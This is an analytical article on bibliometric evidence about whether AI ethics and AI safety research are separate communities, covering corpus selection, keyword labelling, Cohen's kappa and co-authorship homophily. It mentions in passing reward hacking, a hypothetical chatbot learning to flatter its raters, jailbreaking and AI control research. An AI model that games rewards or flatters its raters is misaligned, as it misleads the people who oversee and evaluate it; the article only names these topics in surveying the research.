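# Citation and co-authorship evidence on the separation of AI ethics and AI safety research

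## The two research communities and the claim that they are separate

AI ethics research and AI safety research both study the harm that AI can do and ways to prevent it. AI ethics research concerns fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI, such as a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men. AI safety research concerns making AI systems behave as intended. It includes alignment (giving a system goals that match what people want), robustness (keeping it reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and catastrophic risk, up to humanity losing control of a very capable system. Commentators often describe researchers in the two fields as separate communities. Since 2025 a few research teams have tested that description with bibliometric data, meaning records of who writes papers with whom, who cites whom and which words each group uses.

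The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" look interchangeable to an outsider. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in November 2022 that he had thought so only months earlier. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers this remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

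### What each field studies and where it came from

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics research to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the branch of social science that examines how technologies come about and whom they serve. AI ethics researchers typically study systems that sort people. ACM FAccT, one of the field's two main conferences, lists credit, insurance, health care, parole, social security and immigration among the areas where algorithms now help make decisions, and entrenched bias and weakened due process among the dangers. A well-known early example of this research is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared how accurately commercial software classified the gender of faces across skin tones and sexes.

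AI safety research started further from universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, traces modern alignment work to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and whose writing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) drew in many of today's researchers. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip thought experiment, in which a highly intelligent machine told only to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety research centre at Berkeley in 2016.

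That same year Dario Amodei and colleagues turned the worry into an engineering programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They set out five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work is too plentiful or too hard for people to check. Much of the field's money and many of its ideas came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and counts AI among the gravest risks. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions then held the field together as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

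The fields also diagnose failures differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers tend to blame social arrangements whose old inequities the system has absorbed and now spreads. If a bank's lending model rejected most applicants from one poor district, a safety researcher might ask whether "predict repayment" captured what the bank wanted. An ethics researcher would more likely ask why the district's repayment records look as they do, who answers for the rejections and how applicants can contest them. A single paper could ask all of these questions, which is partly why the boundary is hard to draw.

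Häggström defines safety research narrowly, as research about existential risk from AI, and ethics research as work on bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property, energy use and other problems with present technology. Roytburg and Miller also count robustness as safety, so a paper on protecting an image classifier from doctored pictures falls inside the field even if its authors never considered extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a still wider account, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. *Gender Shades* would then be safety research, and there would be no gap left to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that this account fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Any measured degree of separation depends in part on which definition is used.

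### Where each field publishes

Ethics researchers have had their own conferences since 2018. FAT* (2018), named for fairness, accountability and transparency, first met that February at New York University's law school, and its organisers expected more than 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. It grew out of a workshop that had run for over four years. According to a historical note in ACM FAccT's records, the conference took its present name, FAccT, right after the 2020 meeting. The other main venue, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also dates from 2018. Both publish proceedings, from which anyone can download a list of ethics papers.

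No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). Roytburg and Miller group one specialist meeting, the conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, with FAccT and AIES as a venue for both safety and ethics. Otherwise, safety papers appear among thousands of others at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. AAAI, another large general conference, had a special track on AI alignment in 2026.

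A good deal of safety work goes to no conference at all. Companies and non-profits post technical reports on their own websites, researchers upload preprints to arXiv, and discussion takes place on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Speed is one motive. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has collected other reasons from safety researchers outside academia: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they do not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a large donor to safety research, though the article is hardly a flattering one.)

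Some people inside the field see informal publication as a problem. *An Alignment Journal*, which describes plans for a new peer-reviewed journal, complains that feedback is very uneven and that only the most popular work gets expert scrutiny. Informal publication also makes the two fields harder to compare. A survey of conference papers probably covers a larger share of ethics research than of safety research, and the safety researchers it misses may well be the ones with the least contact with anyone else.

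### What the separation claim says

The quarrel between the fields became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who also study AI's harms and thought the letter prioritized speculative risks over damage the industry was already doing.

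The separation claim, in its testable form, is that members of the two fields write mostly with their own colleagues, cite mostly their own literature and use largely different terms. Roytburg and Miller defend this claim, at least for collaboration, and describe a "schism". Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two camps a false binary, because opinions about AI divide people along many lines that do not coincide. A further claim is that money caused the separation. On this account, donors worried about existential risk paid for a safety field with its own institutes, training programmes and forums, and its members then had little need of ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru comes close to this view in a *Wired* essay that Roytburg and Miller cite, which faults effective altruists for founding and funding the institutes, companies and university groups that promote their brand of AI safety.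 *Measuring the Machine* (2026) accepts that financial interests contribute to the divide but calls it simplistic to attribute the divide to those interests and competitive drives alone.

Gebru's charge is about who built one of the fields. It explains the separation only if, without the donors' money, more safety researchers would have worked with ethics researchers, and a list of donors cannot show that.

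Researchers disagree less than it seems about whether the fields are separate. Bristow and colleagues object mainly to a caricature of what people believe. They accept most of Roytburg and Miller's claim about social contact, writing that the communities come from different academic cultures and in many cases have not substantively interacted. Roytburg and Miller accept that the fields overlap in theme. The sceptics raise a harder problem when they question whether there are only two groups. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, likewise describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. An analyst who sorts every paper into ethics or safety has assumed two groups before measuring anything, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list that assumption among the limitations of their own work.

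Writers on the subject tend to confuse hostility between the two fields with separation. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to give way, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. This is an impression, and Häggström acknowledges sympathizing mostly with safety. Even if it is correct, it does not show how far apart the fields are, because people who attack each other in print have usually read each other's work.

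### Three kinds of link

Published papers provide three kinds of evidence of contact. A co-authorship link joins two people who have written a paper together. A citation link runs from a paper to an earlier one in its reference list. A shared word joins two papers that use the same term. These kinds of evidence can support different conclusions, as an invented example with five authors and four papers shows. Papers 1 and 2 are ethics research, and papers 3 and 4 are safety research.

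| Paper | Authors | Subject | Cites | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | Bias against women in a hiring program | none of these | bias, audit |
| 2 | Ben, Cleo | Whether a bank owes refused applicants an explanation | paper 1 | explanation, accountability |
| 3 | Dev, Edie | A chatbot that learns to flatter the people who rate it | paper 1 | reward, feedback |
| 4 | Edie | Tracing a neural network's output to its inner workings | paper 3 | explanation, circuit |

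The three co-authorship links are Ana with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Dev with Edie. Edie wrote paper 4 alone, so it adds no links. Each link joins two authors in the same field, so by this measure the two fields are completely separate.

There are also three citations, but one of them crosses between the two communities. Dev and Edie cited paper 1 as evidence that human judges bring their own prejudices to a rating. Neither ethics paper cites a safety paper. The word "explanation" also connects papers 2 and 4, although Edie has never written with Ben or Cleo, does not cite paper 2 and may never have read it. A citation connects papers 1 and 3, but they have no main term in common.

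If Cleo were added as a second author of paper 4, one co-authorship link in four would cross between the fields, and a chain of four links would connect Ana to Dev through Ben, Cleo and Edie. The citations and vocabulary would not change.

Real research is similar. Writing a paper together takes months and usually some occasion to meet, such as a common employer, supervisor or conference, while citing a stranger takes one line. A citation may also be unfriendly. An ethics paper that mentions a safety paper only to call it a distraction produces the same link as one that builds on its method. Comparing the two fields' vocabulary can make them look closer or further apart than they are. Both talk about alignment, but Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers use the word for a problem of control and ethics researchers for a problem of justice. A count of shared words would also miss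 the overlap between what ethics researchers discuss as transparency and what safety researchers call interpretability, which both deal with models whose workings nobody can see.

Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship because they consider citations noisy and a poor guide to how readers received a work. *What holds AI safety together*, a map of AI safety research by social science PhD students at Columbia University, uses co-authorship for similar reasons. The students add that they could find no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. Co-authorship is a reasonable measure of who works with whom, but it doesn't show whether the two sides read each other. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method measures social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the two communities.

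Most of the available figures come from three studies. Roytburg and Miller's study, released in December 2025 and published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, examines co-authorship in ethics and safety papers from twelve conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, released in March 2026 and since revised, compares the words and topics of a set of ethics papers and a set of safety papers, and grades how much papers in each field engage with the other field. The Columbia students' map covers 200 safety papers and no ethics papers, so it offers evidence of how cohesive the safety field is but cannot measure its distance from ethics.

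## Choosing the papers and labelling the authors

To measure any separation, a research team first has to choose a corpus (the papers it will analyse) and a rule for assigning papers and authors to a field. All its results depend on these two choices. Roytburg and Miller selected papers by keyword, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mostly by conference and employer, and the Columbia students by hand. One team can label a paper as safety while another labels it as ethics and the third leaves it out.

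### Selecting papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in twelve venues. Four are general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and three are specialist meetings (FAccT, AIES and SaTML). The other five cover natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The records for those five came from the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, and the rest came from DBLP, a general index of computer science. DBLP holds no abstracts, so Roytburg and Miller fetched them from three other services and found one for 97.7% of the papers. NeurIPS had the largest gap, with 801 abstracts missing. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML had not yet been published.

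They then drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, asked a graduate researcher from each field to review them, and kept every paper that matched at least one. (Their appendix lists only 81 and 82 terms, so readers can't repeat the search exactly from the paper alone.) They tested the keywords on 225 papers with known labels: 75 on ethics, 75 on safety and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety keywords matched 68 of the 75 safety papers (90.67%), and the ethics keywords matched 60 of the 75 ethics papers (80%). False positives were common, at 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics.

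The true positive rates are probably too high, because the test papers came from the reference lists of the same surveys that supplied the keywords. A paper that uses unusual terms is less likely to be cited in a survey and also less likely to match keywords taken from one.

The false positive rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the pipeline. If 56% of unrelated NeurIPS papers matched an ethics keyword, at least half of all NeurIPS papers should have passed the search, but only 1,970 of 15,407 did (12.8%). Roytburg and Miller may have also counted safety papers that matched an ethics keyword as false positives. That would explain the figures only if nearly all 75 safety papers matched an ethics keyword, but in the final corpus fewer than 10% of papers match both keyword lists. Perhaps they applied the keywords differently in the test, for instance to longer texts.

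To remove false positives, they added a second filter, giving the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of eight and asking whether each paper's main topic was AI ethics or AI safety. Their instructions excluded papers that only apply AI to another domain, and datasets or surveys that add nothing new to either field. This step reduced the set from roughly 11,800 papers to 6,442, with 20,690 authors.

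Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions, and Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between them. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. The annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 cases, or exactly 0.925, so the reported figure appears to be p_o rather than kappa. Kappa would be 0.85 if both annotators accepted half of the papers (p_e = 0.5), but only 0.58 if both accepted 90% (p_e = 0.82). Each annotator also agreed with the model on more than nine cases in ten, which is reassuring about the papers it accepted but doesn't measure how many relevant papers the keywords missed.

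The sample of 120 came from ACL 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022. A wider sample might have exposed an unexplained difference between ICLR and NeurIPS. The model kept 602 of the 613 ICLR papers that reached it (98%) but only 1,038 of the 1,970 from NeurIPS (53%). The two conferences publish much the same kind of research, so a gap this large suggests that the search or the filter worked differently for each.

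The mix of venues also determines what "ethics" means in this study. A third of the final corpus, 2,156 papers, comes from the language-processing venues, where hate speech, misinformation and gender bias in text are established topics and also ethics keywords. FAccT and AIES, the two main ethics conferences, together supply 1,349 papers, so at least 54% of the 2,959 papers that match only ethics keywords came from other venues. Many of those papers' authors may never have attended FAccT or thought of themselves as AI ethics researchers.

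### Turning keywords into labels

Roytburg and Miller score each paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by all its keyword matches. If an abstract contains "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "hate speech", two of its three matches are safety keywords, so the paper scores 0.67. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and one that scores anything in between is mixed. They combine the scores of an author's papers in the same way, so a single paper from the other field makes an author mixed, however many others they have written.

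The result depends heavily on a few ambiguous words. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "AI transparency" are on the safety list, while "transparency" alone is on the ethics list. A FAccT paper about how a bank should explain a refused loan counts as pure safety if its abstract contains "explainability" and no ethics keyword. Adding the word "transparency" would make it mixed. A search that also matches words inside longer phrases would count "AI transparency" for both fields. "Testing", "validation" and "honesty" are safety keywords too, so a paper that measures gender bias and mentions its testing procedure is mixed. The ethics keyword "marginalization" is also a routine term in probability theory.

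The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but it did not correct these labels. Although it was instructed to categorize every paper it accepted as ethics or safety, Roytburg and Miller took their labels from the keyword counts. Comparing the two sets of labels would be an easy and informative check.

| Label | Papers | All authors | Authors with at least two papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
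| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

The last column matters most because Roytburg and Miller build their author network only from people with at least two papers in the corpus. Just over half of those people (51.0%) are mixed, which is surprising for a study that reports a schism. This figure can be read in two quite different ways.

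It could mean that researchers who stay in the area often work on both sides. An author with two papers drawn at random from this corpus would be labelled mixed 59% of the time, and one with three about 81% of the time. Real authors are mixed less often, so they do specialize, though far from completely.

The figure could also come from stray keywords. About 9.5% of papers match both lists. If each paper by a researcher who works only on safety had that chance of containing an ethics keyword, a researcher with five papers would have a 39% chance of being labelled mixed. Only reading some of the mixed authors' papers could show which explanation accounts for more of the 2,328. Homophily, the share of links within a group, depends a good deal on how an analyst counts links to mixed authors.

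### Selecting by venue and organisation

For ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took all 1,775 papers that FAccT (942) and AIES (833) had published since 2018, without selecting by keyword. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from two other sources.

One collection came from an earlier review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They had searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic publications, for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following references from 11 influential works. They screened the papers by title and abstract, then by full text, and rejected those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 of the 2,783 papers. The largest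 group concerned noise and outliers, for example classifiers that stay accurate when some of the training data are wrong. Engineers were working on such problems long before anyone spoke of an AI safety community.

The other source was a list of 35 laboratories and researchers whose papers and preprints Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered by hand, using the same exclusion rules. The list includes Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Google Research, Meta and RAND, which also do a great deal of work outside safety. If all 383 earlier papers carried over, nearly four-fifths of the safety corpus came from this list. One paper in the corpus defines continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that never stop learning, which many readers would call ordinary machine learning.

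Labelling by venue helps when the next step is to compare vocabulary, because the words in an ethics paper played no part in its selection. But a safety paper presented at AIES counts as ethics. The ethics set includes papers on jailbreaking, which means tricking a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions. It also includes a 2025 paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi on what counts as an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations. Roytburg and Miller's keywords would put that paper on the safety side. The ethics set also lacks the research on bias in language that makes up much of Roytburg and Miller's ethics half.

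Selection by employer causes a different problem when the corpus is reused to study co-authorship. Colleagues write papers together, so a safety set gathered laboratory by laboratory will contain many links within the group because of how it was gathered. It will also miss the many safety researchers who work elsewhere. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a survey posted on LessWrong, identified about 2,300 safety papers at three large conferences and could connect only about 600 of them to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Its authors estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would not change this result much.

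### Selecting by hand

According to *What holds AI safety together*, the Columbia students wanted to collect the papers that practitioners regard as the canon of AI safety. They considered quantitative criteria but worried that keywords would misrepresent such a fragmented, interdisciplinary field. Instead, they started from landmark papers and added others by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They compared the result with four expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The papers date from 2015 to 2025 and have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

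They posted the map, asked for criticism and received some good objections. One reader pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, has contributed to about 185 papers. Adding the output of similar programmes would bring the corpus to 400 or 500 papers, many of them not in the original 200. The omission could also affect the students' finding that universities dominate the network, since fellows may list their university instead of the programme where they did the work. The students agreed that the finding could be an artefact and promised to check.

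Another reader objected that the students had in effect selected whatever LessWrong and a few well-known academics treat as canonical, and that they should say so. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone has about 5,000 citing papers, a far larger population than the students' sample even after strict filtering. The students replied that every purposive sample reflects someone's opinion. That is true, but they searched for the work of prominent researchers and then measured which researchers were prominent in the network, so their search partly determined the result.

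A hand-picked corpus of two hundred papers is a weak sample of the whole field, but it is small enough for someone to read every paper, confirm every author's identity and correct every affiliation. That is impossible with 6,442 papers.

Reading the papers also shows how many irrelevant ones an automatic search returns. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers from the ACL Anthology and found that 497 focused on alignment. Restricting the set to text-based work with a social dimension left 281.

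### Preprints and forum posts

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they have not passed peer review, many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice, and nobody can search all of arXiv for relevant work without following connections between authors. The last reason is a good one, since a corpus built by following connections will look well connected even if the field is not. Double counting is a real but manageable risk, although matching the versions of a paper takes work because titles can change. The LessWrong survey found 45 papers at ICML 2026 whose titles had changed significantly between submission and publication.

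Leaving out preprints and posts excludes more safety research in some periods than in others. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected the alignment literature from before ChatGPT, including 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. Theoretical work appeared mainly on the forum and applied work mainly on arXiv. In a 2022 survey described in *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents called the forum their primary platform for sharing research. A corpus of conference papers from that period would have missed much of the theory and the people who wrote it.

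These figures are now out of date, because safety research has since moved into conferences on a large scale. The LessWrong survey used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It found 9 safety papers from 2019 and 999 from 2026, not yet including NeurIPS 2026. The 2026 papers make up 43% of all the safety papers it found, and all of them appeared after the end of Roytburg and Miller's corpus. Some safety topics are still rare at these conferences, however. The survey found 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing damage even if it is trying to, and 5 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them.

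Kirchner and colleagues' data showed a false drop in output after 2019 because their collection for the later years was incomplete. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's dataset may have a similar problem. They give July 9, 2025 as the retrieval date for the whole dataset, but the ethics set includes papers that AIES published that October. If the safety set stops earlier, a comparison of the two sets for the most recent year would cover unequal periods.

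Forum posts would be hard to add because many authors use pseudonyms, posts rarely have formal reference lists, and people can collaborate through long comment exchanges without being listed as co-authors. An analyst could reasonably leave posts out of the main network and use them separately to check whether the missing authors differ from those included.

### Larger databases and broader definitions

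Another option is to start from a database of nearly all academic articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks AI safety research across a collection of hundreds of millions of articles. Staff labelled a sample by hand, then used keyword rules and other heuristics, each at least 74% precise, to label many more articles and train a classifier on them. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and acknowledged that the classifier sometimes produces false positives.

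Those totals are so much larger mainly because ETO defines AI safety broadly. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This includes explainability, undesired bias and any method that implements a specific notion of fairness, but excludes theoretical argument about what fairness is and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Algorithmic fairness and gender bias were therefore among the notable clusters of "AI safety" research. The ETO data are useful for tracking growth or comparing countries, but an analyst who used them to represent safety in a comparison with ethics would count a large part of AI ethics research as safety research.

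The definition of AI safety also affects which organisations rank highest. In ETO's *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon has the most articles, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588. In the LessWrong survey, which classifies fairness separately, MATS leads the most papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila and Google DeepMind.

The table applies four of these rules to three kinds of paper.

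| Paper | Keyword counts (Roytburg and Miller's method) | Venue and organisation (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method) | Trained classifier (the Observatory's method) | Language model with four classes (the LessWrong survey's method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, at AIES | Safety, or mixed if an ethics keyword appears | Ethics | Safety | Not covered |
| A method for reducing gender bias, at NeurIPS | Ethics, or mixed if a safety keyword appears | Left out, unless a listed laboratory wrote it | Safety | Ethics and fairness |
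| A philosophical argument about fairness, at FAccT | Ethics | Ethics | Left out | Not covered |

ETO's database is large but incomplete. ETO's *Documentation* warns that its figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract, that some records lack author affiliations, and that merging sources can introduce errors. A 2026 update made the affiliation data more accurate, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Older counts by country or institution may therefore differ from newer ones even if the underlying research is the same.

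### Telling authors apart

A co-authorship network connects people, so building one from a database of names requires name disambiguation, which means deciding which records belong to the same person. Two researchers may both be called Wei Zhang, and one researcher may publish as both Maria Silva and M. L. Silva.

Errors in matching author records can create false connections between the fields or remove real ones. Suppose one Wei Zhang studies fairness in hiring and another studies reward hacking. Treating them as one person creates a false mixed author and a false path between the fields. Now suppose Maria Silva wrote one paper on hate speech for ACL and another on jailbreaking for ICLR. If the analyst fails to match the two records, she is counted as two people with one paper each, and a rule that requires at least two papers removes both, along with a real connection between the fields.

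Roytburg and Miller's corpus is vulnerable to the second kind of mistake because it combines records from the ACL Anthology and DBLP, which identify authors differently. DBLP, for example, adds a number to a name that several people share. Roytburg and Miller describe no step for matching authors across the two catalogues or for separating people with the same name. Since the language-processing papers all come from one catalogue and most of the machine-learning papers from the other, failed matches would tend to remove people who move between those areas. Wrongly merged names would tend to add people who don't, and the published figures don't show which error is larger.

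Persistent identifiers such as ORCID numbers settle many ambiguous names where authors have supplied them. For the rest, an analyst can compare affiliations, co-authors and research topics. Topic is a poor guide here, because a rule that splits a name when its papers fall into two fields would count every researcher who works in both as two people. If time is limited, it makes sense to hand-check authors with the most links across the two fields, since a single error there can alter many paths in the network.

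### Checklist for a corpus and its labels

- Write down the definition of each field before collecting anything, and name three borderline papers with the side each belongs on.
- List every source with its start date, end date and retrieval date, and make sure both fields cover the same period.
- Publish the complete keyword lists, and state whether the search covers titles, abstracts or full texts and whether it matches words inside longer phrases.
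- Test the search on papers that did not supply the keywords, and read a random sample of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.
- Report the number of papers entering and leaving each step at each venue, and investigate any venue whose pass rate is far from that of its neighbours.
- Have two people label a sample of at least a few hundred papers independently, drawn from every venue, and report both raw agreement and kappa.
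- Read the papers of 50 randomly chosen mixed authors and count how many really worked in both fields.
- Try a stricter rule for mixed authors, for example at least two papers or 20% of their output in each field, and report how many change label.
- Describe how the study separates and merges author names, and check the most connected authors by hand.
- Repeat the main analysis with a second way of labelling, such as venue in place of keywords, and once more without the language-processing papers.
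- Estimate who is missing by taking a sample of forum authors and preprint authors and looking up how many appear in the corpus.

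## Measuring who writes with whom

Once every author has a label, an analyst can draw the co-authorship network, with authors as points and co-authorship links between them. The simplest measure of separation is homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group:

H = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE)

Here SS is the number of links between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number between a safety author and an ethics author.

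Homophily is hard to interpret without knowing how many same-group links chance alone would produce. If 90% of the authors in a network worked on safety and co-authors were paired at random, 82% of links would still join two people from the same group (0.9² + 0.1²). *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Co-Authorship Networks at Multiple Scales* (Feng and Kirkley, 2020) gives an example from research on AI in education. Among 5,002 pairs of co-authors, 81% had the same main discipline, but so did 75% of the pairs who had never written together, because most people in the field are computer scientists.

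The assortativity coefficient corrects for this. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined it for any number of groups. For two groups it comes to:

r = (H − C) / (1 − C), where C = a² + b²

Of the two ends of every link, counted across the whole network, a is the share belonging to safety authors and b is the share belonging to ethics authors. C is the homophily that pairing those ends at random would produce. The corrected measure, r, has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with 0 meaning random mixing and 1 meaning complete separation. It is 0 in the lottery example and only about 0.24 for Feng and Kirkley's network, taking 75% as the chance level.

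For comparison, Newman obtained 0.62 for the race of sexual partners in a San Francisco survey and 0.59 for American college football, where teams mostly play within their regional conference.

The coefficient r depends on group sizes as well as preferences. In *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, Karimi and Oliveira (2022) simulated networks with a fixed preference for one's own group, and r fell from 0.6 towards 0 as they shrank the minority. They found the same effect in real data on the gender of computer scientists. Between 1980 and 2010, the smaller group grew from 11% to 21% of authors and r rose to 0.10, while a version adjusted for group size stayed near 0.15. Studies that track safety and ethics over several years need that adjustment because the number of safety papers has grown so quickly. Karimi and Oliveira also show that r can be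 0 when one group strongly prefers its own members and the other strongly prefers outsiders. Publishing the three link counts alongside r lets readers check for both problems.

### The published figures and what they imply

Roytburg and Miller report homophily for the author network described earlier and for a paper network, in which the points are papers and a link joins two papers with an author in common. The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the rest are calculations based on them.

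| | Author network | Paper network |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily, overall (reported) | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Homophily, safety (reported) | 73.5% | 46.5% |
| Homophily, ethics (reported) | 68.2% | 61.6% |
| Safety–safety links per cross-field link | 2.77 | 0.87 |
| Ethics–ethics links per cross-field link | 2.14 | 1.60 |
| Overall homophily, recalculated | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Homophily expected by chance | 51% | 52% |
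| Assortativity coefficient | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The overall figure for authors is higher than the figure for either group because each group's figure leaves out the links inside the other group. The safety figure, SS / (SS + SE), is 73.5%, so there are 73.5 / 26.5 = 2.77 links between safety authors for every cross-field link. The ethics figure is 68.2%, which gives 68.2 / 31.8 = 2.14 links between ethics authors for every cross-field link. Together, that makes 4.92 links within a field for every cross-field link, and 4.92 / 5.92 is 83.1%, the overall figure that Roytburg and Miller report.

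The same ratios imply that safety authors hold 55% of the link ends and ethics authors 45%, so random pairing would put about 51% of links within a field. The coefficient is then (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.66. Karimi and Oliveira's adjustment would hardly change it because the groups are so evenly matched.

The group figures also understate how much a typical author collaborates within their own field. The formula counts a link between two authors in the same field once, although it is a within-field collaboration for both of them. When each link is counted once for each author, 85% of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and 81% of ethics authors' collaborations are with other ethics authors.

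In the paper network, safety and ethics papers both link within their own group much more often than chance would predict. Safety's 46.5% may look like a sign that safety papers connect mostly to ethics papers, but random pairing would give only about 25% by this way of counting, and about 43% for ethics. Safety's figure is lower than ethics' mainly because ethics papers hold 61% of the link ends. The corpus has almost equal numbers of pure safety and pure ethics papers, so ethics papers must have more links each, perhaps because a few prolific authors wrote many of them.

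An assortativity of 0.66 is high for scientific collaboration. In *Collaboration in sensor network research*, Pepe and Rodriguez (2009) studied 291 authors connected with a research centre that five Californian universities jointly ran. Over seven years, the coefficient ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 for academic department and from 0.44 to 0.58 for institution. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because the centre's purpose was to bring disciplines and universities together. It is unfair in another, because Pepe and Rodriguez took their labels from personal web pages and CVs, whereas Roytburg and Miller took theirs from the papers that also supply the links.

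Large teams can also distort the figures. A paper with three authors creates three links, but one with 20 authors creates 190. If all 20 work on safety, that paper adds about as many within-field links as 63 three-author papers. Pepe and Rodriguez used a weighting proposed by Newman, in which each link from a paper with n authors counts as 1 / (n − 1). The 20-author paper then counts for about as much as seven three-author papers. Roytburg and Miller define homophily both with and without weights, but their weights reflect how many papers two people wrote together and don't adjust for the number of authors on each paper. Large teams are common at AI companies, so it would be worth recounting the links with Newman's weights.

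### Where the mixed authors went

The recalculation works only if every counted link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, because links to a third group of mixed authors would have added to the total and broken the match. The same formula reproduces, to within rounding, all ten overall figures that Roytburg and Miller publish, including eight that they computed after removing the best-connected authors or papers. Yet 51% of the people in the author network are mixed by Roytburg and Miller's own definition, so they must have dropped these authors or assigned them to a side.

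At least some mixed authors must have received a field label, because 16.9% of the counted links cross between fields. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so they cannot have written a paper together. If only pure authors had been counted, homophily would be 100% regardless of whom people chose to write with.

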